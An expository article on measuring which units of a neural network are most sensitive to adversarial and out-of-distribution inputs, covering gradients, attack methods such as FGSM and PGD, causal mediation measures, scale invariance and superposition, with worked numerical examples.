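# Finding the units of a neural network that are most sensitive to adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

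## What units, perturbations and sensitivity are

A neural network uses a long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word. These operations produce thousands or millions of intermediate values. Sometimes a small change to the input changes the output completely, but it does not affect all the intermediate values equally. Some barely change, some change a great deal without influencing the output, and some change and alter the output. Research on unit-level sensitivity tries to distinguish these cases. It draws on studies of adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error), studies of networks given data unlike their training data, and interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's outputs by what happens inside it.

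### Networks, activations and units

Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, build a network small enough to write out in full. It takes the two coordinates of a point on a map and returns two numbers. If the first is larger, the point goes into category A, otherwise into category B. The network has a layer of two neurons and then a layer of three between its input and output layers. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. If the vector a holds the outputs of one layer, the next layer's outputs are σ(Wa + b), where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. Here σ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Many image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which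 keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

This network has 23 weights and biases. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on examples with known answers. Higham and Higham use half the squared distance between output and target, but classifiers more often use the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, so every activation depends only on the input.

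In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each neuron receives only a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights at every position. Each such set of weights produces a grid of activations called a channel. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 channels, each computed from patches 11 pixels square.

Transformers, the design behind current language models and many vision models, split the input into pieces (words, or squares of an image) and keep a vector of numbers for each. For each piece, an attention head computes how much weight to give the others, then adds a weighted mix of their information to that piece's vector. Each layer has several heads, which researchers can score separately. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) does this for the first layer of FARE, an image encoder trained to resist attacks. The score is a Shapley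 value, a head's average contribution across the possible combinations of the other heads. The heads that contributed most to robustness attended to blank white regions of the picture.

"Unit" here means any internal component that someone scores separately: a neuron, a channel, an attention head, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a pattern across many neurons that a separate procedure extracts.

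### Gradients and Jacobians

A derivative says how fast one quantity changes as another changes, in the limit of small changes. The gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x collects one derivative for every number in the input. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker increases the loss by computing the gradient with respect to the input instead and moving the input in that direction.

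Each activation in a layer has its own gradient with respect to the input. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J, whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of activation i with respect to input number j. Each row therefore describes how one unit responds to every part of the input. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the layer's activations by Jδ. For a 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours (3,072 numbers) and a layer of 512 neurons, the Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries.

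Because the network is nonlinear, all of these entries depend on the input. A ReLU neuron whose sum is −0.1 has a derivative of zero, so its sensitivity in the Jacobian is zero, but an input change that raises the sum by 0.5 increases its activation from 0 to 0.4.

### Budgets and worst-case perturbations

Four kinds of input change recur in this literature: random noise, worst-case or adversarial perturbation, structured perturbation, and a shift of the whole input distribution. Their sizes can be compared using a norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the input numbers, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that an experiment allows.

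A perturbation budget can only be interpreted together with the norm used to measure it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant image classifiers, tests models on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and, in separate tests, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ∞ budget lets every colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

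Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought adversarial inputs to light in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, usually too small to see. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly legible, but accuracy was still 51%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

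Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too nearly linear, whereas the first guesses had been that they are extremely nonlinear. If a neuron sums n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. This movement grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, ε = 8/255 and weights of magnitude 0.01, the sum moves by 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the sum would typically move by εm√n, or about 0.017.

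Goodfellow and colleagues supported this with a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. It told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, which rose to 99% under attack, so the effect does not require depth or nonlinearity. It is less clear whether linearity causes the effect in deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces along the attack direction than along a random one. This contradicts the assumption of a single linear region, but it does not rule out the adding-up mechanism, since neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes.

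The linear argument leads to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)). This takes little computation, but it uses one gradient for the whole step. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produces error rates of only 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for budgets from 2 to 32.

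Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each and projecting the result back inside the budget whenever it falls outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, although there might still be isolated points with higher loss that gradients do not find.

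Adversarial training runs such an attack during training, so that the network learns weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss within the budget, E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where y is the correct label.

In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%. The method has improved since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench (under the ℓ∞ budget) at 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack. But adversarially trained models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, depending on the dataset and budget, compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture. Large commercial systems are also vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai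 and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled production vision-language models with small image changes made with plain PGD on public models.

### Random noise, structured changes and shifted data

Random noise is a poor substitute for an adversarial attack, even when the noise is much larger. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found that a small attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, drawn from a ball with five times the radius of the successful attack. Only 2.57% of those images were misclassified under any of them. At ten times the radius, about 41% were. They explain that near a roughly flat decision boundary, the chance that a random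 direction leads across it shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A unit that changes little under noise may therefore be highly sensitive in a direction that noise almost never samples.

Structured perturbations lie between these extremes. They belong to a restricted family, such as blur, fog or a change of contrast, and nobody tailors them to the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, assembled fifteen types of corruption at five severities each and applied them to ImageNet pictures. Their measure is the classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions, where adversarial robustness looks at the minimum over everything the budget allows. Progress on clean pictures did not carry over neatly. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50 the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the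 extra error that corruption added hardly changed. (Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions, so the border with random noise is partly a matter of convention.)

A structured perturbation can also be a single fixed pattern. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through 10,000 images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest change that would push that image across the decision boundary, then shrank the pattern back to within a size limit. They computed patterns for six networks, changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of about 250. Each pattern changed its network's label for between 78% and 94% of the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to make the patterns. This is convenient for finding sensitive units because the perturbation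 is the same for every image, so any differences in response come from the image and the network.

In a distribution shift, the whole population of inputs changes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a chatbot's users switch to another language. The new inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the network's training data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats adversarial examples as one form of out-of-distribution data. This is reasonable, but sensitivity to the two is measured differently. An adversarial example comes with an original, so one can subtract a unit's activation on the original from its activation on the adversarial example. A scan from the new machine usually has no counterpart from the old one, so one has to compare the unit's activations over two collections of inputs.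 The result then depends on the reference distribution, the set of inputs over which one averages.

### From input to unit to output

Whatever the disturbance, it reaches the output by way of the units. Consider two of them, with a single input number x. Unit A has activation 10x, and the output ignores it. Unit B has activation x, and the output multiplies it by 5. Raise x by 0.1: A moves by 1, B by 0.1, and the output by 0.5, all of it through B. Ranked by movement, A comes first. Ranked by responsibility for the change in the output, A comes last. For a layer through which everything passes, the chain rule gives the general form:

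∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (∂f/∂aᵢ)(∂aᵢ/∂xⱼ),

where f is one output number, aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and each term pairs a unit's response to the input with the output's response to the unit.

Four measurements along this chain recur below. Gain is how much an activation changes per small step of input, and displacement is how far it actually moves. Output effect is how much the output changes when someone alters the unit directly. Mediated effect is the part of the input's influence that passes through the unit.

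Researchers began looking for the units responsible for adversarial examples some years after such examples were discovered, and the paper that first reported them gave a reason to hesitate. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most activated a single unit had no more in common than the images that most activated a random combination of units. They also studied the network by layer, computing an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to nearly 800,000, which is far too loose to locate a fault. They noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist.

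In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared each unit's activation on a clean image with its activation on the attacked version, and identified the units that changed most. (Their "neuron" is a whole channel.) In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) instead measured how little a neuron's output must change to flip the classification. For the last hidden layer, this is the correct class's lead over a rival divided by the difference between the neuron's weights towards the two classes. If the correct class leads by 2 points and the neuron's weight towards the rival is larger by 0.5, the neuron's output must rise by 4 to erase the lead. This calculation doesn't show whether any permitted input change can produce that rise.

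The right ranking depends on its purpose. Someone explaining a failure wants the units that carried the disturbance to the output, which in the toy network means B. Detectors of out-of-distribution inputs compute a score from a network's late activations and raise a flag when the score crosses a threshold. Unit A would work well for this, since it moves ten times as far as B and doesn't need to influence the output.

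Repair is the most demanding use. Gonçalves and colleagues describe earlier defences based on the observation that fragile features often concentrate in particular channels. These defences suppressed those channels image by image. Silencing A would achieve nothing, while silencing B would stop the disturbance but also remove everything useful that B contributes on ordinary inputs.

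## Choosing which quantity to rank units by

Ranking units by gain, displacement, output effect or mediated effect can give different orders, so a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity was used. To define these quantities, let hᵢ(x) be the activation of unit i on input x, and let x′ = x + δ be a changed input. Let f(x) be the scalar output of interest, such as the correct class's score minus a rival class's score.

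### Definitions

A unit's gain is the most its activation can change per unit of input change, for very small changes:

gainᵢ(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of |∇hᵢ(x) · δ|.

Gain should be computed with the same norm as the perturbation budget. For an ℓ2 budget, a unit's gain is the length of its gradient, and for an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The choice of norm can reverse a ranking. A unit with gradient (3, 0) has a gain of 3 under both norms, while a unit with gradient (2, 2) has a gain of 2.83 under ℓ2 and 4 under ℓ∞. Ranking by gain identifies the units that a tiny, well-aimed input change could move most.

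Displacement is the difference between two runs:

displacementᵢ(x, x′) = hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x).

The change in activation, hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x), shows which units a particular disturbance δ moved. When δ is small, the change is close to ∇hᵢ(x) · δ, so its size cannot be much more than the gain ‖∇hᵢ(x)‖ times ‖δ‖. When δ is larger, the change can be much more than that.

For the other two quantities, someone has to intervene in the network. Write f(x; hᵢ = v) for the output when the network runs on x, but with unit i set to the value v and the later layers recomputed. Then

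output effectᵢ(x, t) = f(x; hᵢ = hᵢ(x) + t) − f(x),

mediated effectᵢ(x, x′) = f(x; hᵢ = hᵢ(x′)) − f(x).

The output effect does not depend on what changes the unit's activation. For a small change t, it is approximately t times the slope ∂f/∂hᵢ. The mediated effect is specific to one input change, and measuring it this way is called activation patching.

Interpretability papers often use "indirect effect" for both the mediated effect and the output effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect effect as the difference in an output metric between a normal run and a run with the unit set to some other value. That value may be the unit's activation on a different input, its average over many inputs, or zero. Only a value taken from the changed input gives the mediated effect of that change. Setting the unit to zero gives an output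 effect.

The ranking also depends on which run we intervene in. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in language models, keeps the original input and inserts the value that a neuron or attention head would take on the altered one. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) instead alters the input and restores the neuron's original value. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and the input change raises h₁ and h₂ from 0 to 1. Inserting either new value alone has no effect, so neither unit appears to matter, but restoring either old value alone removes the whole effect, so each unit appears to be responsible for all of it. The formula above uses insertion.

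Computing an exact mediated effect takes a separate run for each unit and each input. Attribution patching instead uses a first-order estimate, (∂f/∂hᵢ) · (hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x)). *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains that one backward pass gives this estimate for every unit at once, but that the estimate ignores curvature. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching can miss units that matter. Replacing the displacement hᵢ(x′) − hᵢ(x) with its own linear estimate gives the linear mediated effect, (∂f/∂hᵢ)(∇hᵢ(x) · δ). Its largest possible size, divided by the perturbation budget, is the gain multiplied by |∂f/∂hᵢ|.

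### An example with three units

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, three hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(4a − 3b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b)

h3 = ReLU(a − 1.2b)

f = 0.1 h1 + h2 − 5 h3

At the input (1, 1), the activations are 1, 2 and 0. The third is 0 because the sum inside h3 is −0.2. The output is 2.1. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the output and may change each input by up to 0.2 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2).

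The gradient of h1 is (4, −3), so its gain is 7. The gradient of h2 is (1, 1), so its gain is 2. Unit h3 is off and has a gain of 0. The ranking by gain is h1, h2, h3.

The slopes of the output with respect to h1, h2 and h3 are 0.1, 1 and −5, so ranking the units by the size of the slope reverses the ranking by gain. Multiplying each gain by the size of the slope gives linear mediated effects of 0.7, 2 and 0, which rank the units h2, h1, h3. All three rankings are calculated correctly and differ only because they use different quantities.

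An attacker could choose a perturbation by adding up the linear effects of the three units. The gradient of the output is (0.4 + 1, −0.3 + 1) = (1.4, 0.7), so by this method the attacker should lower both inputs. At (0.8, 0.8) the output is 1.68, a drop of 0.42, exactly as the gradient predicts. If the attacker instead raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.2, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 0.14. But the sum inside h3 becomes 1.2 − 0.96 = 0.24, so the unit switches on and the output falls to 1.04. This drop of 1.06 is the largest that the budget allows.

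| Unit | Gain | Linear mediated effect, per unit of budget | Displacement under (−0.2, −0.2) | Mediated effect under (−0.2, −0.2) | Displacement under (+0.2, −0.2) | Mediated effect under (+0.2, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.02 | +1.4 | +0.14 |
| h2 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.24 | −1.20 |

So h3, which ranks last by gain and by linear mediated effect, accounts for more than the entire worst-case drop, and h1 slightly offsets it. No change can switch h3 on until the budget exceeds about 0.09, and up to that point the linear ranking is exactly right. Above a budget of about 0.12, the attack through h3 does more damage than the one along the gradient.

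The output effect ranked h3 first, but partly by luck. It would have given the same score to a unit that no permitted input could switch on, if that unit's outgoing weight were −5.

Rankings by different quantities also conflict in real networks. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text given to language models with typos, scanning errors and similar noise. For each layer, they measured how far the activations moved from their values on the clean text, and how often restoring the clean activations at that layer corrected an answer that the corruption had made wrong. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the layers whose activations moved more tended to be those where restoration corrected fewer answers, with correlation coefficients from −0.72 to −0.88.

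This evidence is about layers rather than single units, and it is weaker than the coefficients suggest. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent points. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, showed a positive correlation of 0.389, but Labiosa and colleagues set it aside because even restoring every layer recovered only 60% of its answers. Still, if movement and responsibility were noisy measurements of the same thing, the first two models' correlations should have been positive.

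### Two opposite uses of "neuron sensitivity"

Zhang et al. and Suri and Evans both call their scores "neuron sensitivity", but high scores have opposite meanings. Zhang et al. measure an average displacement, so a high score marks a sensitive unit. Suri and Evans measure the smallest change that flips the classification, so a high score marks an insensitive unit, one that has little effect on the output.

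The two definitions can disagree sharply, as the three-unit network shows. Suppose the predicted class changes when the output falls below 1.5, which takes a drop of 0.6. To cause that drop, h3 would have to rise by only 0.12, h2 would have to fall by 0.6, and h1 would have to fall by 6, which no input could produce because h1 is at 1 and cannot go below 0. The definition of Suri and Evans therefore makes h3 the most sensitive unit and h1 the least. Under the attack (+0.2, −0.2), the definition of Zhang and colleagues makes h1 the most sensitive, with a displacement of 1.4. Readers should check which definition of "sensitive neurons" a paper uses before comparing its results with another paper's.

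### Why raw gains are not comparable

Because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies its activation by c. If we also divide its outgoing weights by c, the next layer receives the same input as before. The unit's gain is now c times as large, even though the network computes the same function.

In the example, we can multiply the incoming weights of h1 by 1/10 and its outgoing weight by 10 without changing the network's output for any input. The unit becomes ReLU(0.4a − 0.3b) with an outgoing weight of 1. Its gain falls from 7 to 0.7, below the 2 of h2, so the ranking by gain becomes h2, h1, h3.

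Displacement scales in the same way as gain, and so does the smallest flipping change of Suri and Evans. The slope ∂f/∂hᵢ scales by 1/c. The mediated effect multiplies a quantity that grows by c with one that shrinks by c, so it stays the same. (The exact version is unaffected too, since the later layers receive the same numbers.)

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves a version of this for scores used to decide which units to prune, and tests how much rescaling changes the selection. One score is the variance of a unit's activation. The other multiplies that variance by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights, so the unit's scale cancels. Asiaee used each score to keep 128 of the 256 units in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, rescaled every unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and selected again. Asiaee measured overlap as the number of units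 in both selections divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.346 with the variance score, about the one third expected from two random selections, and 1.000 with the corrected score. Even with factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap with the variance score was only 0.371.

The problem also arises in Llama-style language models, which use SwiGLU layers instead of ReLU layers. Each hidden unit in a SwiGLU layer multiplies a plain weighted sum by a gate, which is a second weighted sum passed through a smooth nonlinear function. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that scaling the gate's weights changes the network's function, but the plain sum's weights can be scaled by c without changing it if the outgoing weights are scaled by 1/c. Because the plain sum can be rescaled this way, the unit's gain is still arbitrary.

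Attention heads can also be rescaled without changing the network's function, as Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Kim's experiments concern gradients with respect to weights, which are used to choose heads to prune, but rescaling changes those rankings for the same reason. Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two versions of an ELECTRA sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning, but their rankings differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version had 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%.

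It is less clear how much this matters in networks that nobody has deliberately rescaled. Kim found only a mild imbalance between paired attention weights in eight public models, which factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would correct. However, some standard methods of quantisation (storing a network at lower numerical precision) deliberately rescale units before rounding. A ranking by raw gain could therefore change when an engineer prepares a model for deployment, even though the rescaling doesn't change the model's outputs.

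### Ways of removing the scale

The most familiar remedy is to divide a unit's gain or displacement by the standard deviation of its activation over the reference distribution. The ratio measures the unit's movement relative to its ordinary variation. Rescaling the unit by a factor c multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by c, so the ratio does not change.

Standardised gain picks out units that respond to unusual combinations of inputs, which is often useful for finding weaknesses. Suppose first that a and b vary independently around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of h1 is then 0.25 and that of h2 about 0.071, so their standardised gains are nearly equal, at 28.0 and 28.3. In general, when a unit is close to linear and the inputs vary independently and equally, large weights raise its gain and its standard deviation together, so standardising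 removes most of the differences between units. If a and b instead always rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels tend to, the standard deviations become 0.05 and 0.1, and the standardised gains 140 and 20. Unit h1 stands out because it responds to a and b moving in opposite directions, which never happens in the data.

Dividing by the standard deviation fails for units that hardly vary. In the second case, h3 is never on, so its standard deviation and gain are both 0 and its score is undefined, even though the worst attack acts through it. Suri and Evans, who used the standard deviation in a first version of a training penalty, encountered such units. In their adversarially trained networks, attacks aimed at a single neuron succeeded less often the larger the neuron's flipping change, but this pattern held only for about the first 400 of the 512 neurons. They attributed this to the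 remaining neurons having almost no variance over the dataset. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids the division by zero but makes the score depend on the unit's scale again, because the constant does not grow with c. For ReLU units, it is safer to exclude those that are active on less than some fraction of the reference inputs, since rescaling does not change that fraction.

Another option is to divide the displacement by the unit's own activation on the original input. This also cancels rescaling, and it needs no reference distribution. But ReLU units are often at or near zero, where small changes produce large scores. A unit that goes from 0.01 to 0.05 scores 4, while one that goes from 10 to 15 scores 0.5, and for h3 the score is again undefined. Zhang and colleagues used this ratio to compare layers. In an ordinarily trained network, it jumped from between 1 and 2 just before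 one late ReLU to about 20 just after it, probably in large part because of small denominators. This version is therefore hard to recommend for ranking ReLU units.

The mediated effect needs no normalisation because it is already in units of the output. However, one has to choose an output, and network units that do not influence it score zero, even though they might be useful for detecting strange inputs. The linear version is also unaffected by scale, but it is still incorrect because it gives h3 a score of zero.

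Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, offer a partial fix called conductance. It adds up the linear mediated effect along the straight path between two inputs:

conductanceᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hᵢ)(∇hᵢ · δ) dt, with both derivatives taken at x + tδ.

The conductances of all the units in a layer sum to f(x′) − f(x). On the path from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.8), h3 becomes active 45% of the way along, and the conductances are 0.14, 0 and −1.20, the same as the exact mediated effects. This method works only if x′ is already known.

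Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet pictures, using a blank baseline. They compared each filter's score with the fall in the predicted class's score when they removed that filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for the filter's activation, so activation barely predicted a filter's effect on the output. Activation times gradient did better than both, at 0.92, though they point out that removing filters one at a time favours that measure. When they used the scores to pick five filters for a new classifier, conductance gave an average accuracy of 68.9% over four tasks, against 56.9% for activation times gradient.

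A more ambitious remedy is the influence measure that Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, built to be independent of scale. Let ω be a perturbation of anything in the network. They take the squared change in an objective f and divide it by the squared distance that the predicted probabilities move, for whichever small perturbation makes this ratio largest. The result is

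FI = ∇f G⁺ ∇fᵀ,

where ∇f is the derivative of f with respect to ω, and G⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix G. That matrix records how fast the predicted probabilities change with ω. Since the distance is between sets of probabilities, the units of ω drop out, and Shu and Zhu prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the measure unchanged. A plain gradient norm lacks this property.

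Shu and Zhu applied the measure to perturbations of images and weights. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, extended it to language models and averaged it over a dataset. When they zeroed the highest-scoring 1% of a Qwen2 model's parameters, its accuracy on four-option geography questions fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing a random 5% of the parameters made little difference.

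For ranking single units, however, the invariance can go too far. Let ω be a shift in one unit's activation, take two classes, and let f = −log P, where P is the probability of the predicted class. If P′ is the derivative of P with respect to the shift, then ∇f = −P′/P and G = P′²/P + P′²/(1 − P) = P′²/(P(1 − P)). Dividing (∇f)² by G gives

FI = (1 − P)/P.

P′, the only term that depended on the unit, has cancelled. If P is 0.9, every unit with any influence on the output scores 0.11. With more classes the scores can differ, but none can exceed (1 − P)/P. The differences reflect how changing a unit divides probability among the classes, and a unit with a tiny influence can score as high as one with a huge influence. The measure is better for comparing larger groups of parameters on problems with several classes than for ranking individual units.

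No single quantity serves every purpose, but for most purposes there is a reasonable default:

| Purpose | Quantity | Norm | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find units that a tiny input change could move | Gain | The budget's: gradient length for ℓ2, sum of absolute entries for ℓ∞ | Standard deviation over the reference distribution; list rarely active units separately |
| Explain one known failure | Exact mediated effect between the original and changed inputs | None, since the change is given | None |
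| Find units that carry worst-case attacks | Exact mediated effect on attacked inputs, averaged by size | The budget's, used when generating the attacks | None |
| Detect unfamiliar inputs | Displacement from the unit's average on ordinary inputs | None | Standard deviation over ordinary inputs |
| Find units on which a decision depends heavily | Output effect | Absolute change in one activation | Multiply the slope by the unit's standard deviation |
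| Choose units to suppress or stabilise | Mediated effect under attack, set against the output effect of suppression on clean inputs | The budget of the expected attack | None, if both use the same output |

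## Choosing the units: neurons, channels, heads or learned features

Researchers can divide the same layer of a real network into neurons, channels, attention heads, directions or learned features, and each division gives a different ranking. This choice did not arise in the worked example above, which had only three hidden units to score.

Neurons are the simplest choice. They need no extra training, and an intervention on one is exact because it changes a single number. Networks have a great many neurons, though, and scoring whole channels shortens the list. AlexNet's first layer, for example, has more than 250,000 neurons but only 96 channels. A channel's score is usually an average over positions, so a disturbance in one corner of the picture may barely change it. An attention head outputs a vector. Scoring the head only by how far that vector moves discards the direction of the movement,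 which determines whether later layers react.

A unit can also be defined as a direction in activation space, which generalises the neuron. If h is a layer's vector of activations and v is a vector of length 1, the unit's activation is the dot product v · h, and its gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀv, where J is the Jacobian of h with respect to that input. A single neuron is the special case where v has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Because there are infinitely many directions, this definition requires a method for choosing which ones to score.

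In some parts of a network, individual coordinates have no particular meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Rotating this vector and undoing the rotation in the surrounding weights would change the coordinates entirely but leave the network's function the same. Ranking those coordinates is even more arbitrary than ranking by raw gain. Applying a function such as ReLU to each activation separately removes the freedom to rotate. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting basis "privileged" and reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind.

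### Superposition

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but often they don't. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can fit only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The overlap does little harm when features are sparse, with few active on any one input.

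Take a layer with two neurons that stores three features along the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, 0.71).

Later layers read each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activations. Neuron 1 responds to features 1 and 3, so it is polysemantic. Pushing the activations by 0.1 along v₁ raises the reading of feature 3 by 0.071, and pushing them by 0.1 along v₂ as well raises it by another 0.071. The total rise of about 0.14 is larger than the rise for feature 1 or feature 2, although the input contains nothing resembling feature 3.

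Networks can learn to filter out small amounts of interference. If a negative bias and a ReLU remove any reading of feature 3 below 0.1, either push alone has no effect, but the two together exceed the threshold by about 0.04. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the filter removes interference from the combinations of features that ordinary inputs produce, and that attackers get past it by coordinating many small pushes.

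The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. If v₃ is (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same two pushes cancel and feature 3 doesn't change. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares these two arrangements, treating each feature as evidence for a class. An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2. In the first arrangement, this doesn't change the evidence for class 3. In the second, it changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for any other class.

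Equal pushes along v₁ and v₂ amount to a push along v₃, but because the features overlap, an attacker can produce that push from input patterns that have no connection with feature 3. With hundreds of features, each push can be tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same adding-up argument about pixels.

Researchers look for such directions in a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that turns the activations h into a much longer vector z = σ(Wh + b), then rebuilds them as a weighted sum of learned directions, ĥ = Dz + c. It is trained to reconstruct h accurately while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a learned feature that researchers can score like a neuron. If every learned direction has length 1, a feature has a definite scale relative to the layer's activations, which a raw ReLU neuron lacks.

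### Does overlap cause adversarial vulnerability?

Elhage and colleagues ran the first test on toy networks that compress a sparse list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks, because other good explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

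Gorton and Lewis extended the test to 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units. The training data ranged from features that were always active to features active a tenth of the time, and the attacks were limited to 10% of the average input's ℓ2 norm. Sparser data produced more superposition and more vulnerability, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. They also trained the same kind of network on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity.

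In toy networks, then, the influence seems to run both ways. A weakness of the first experiment is that changing the sparsity also changes the data on which the networks are attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect they found.

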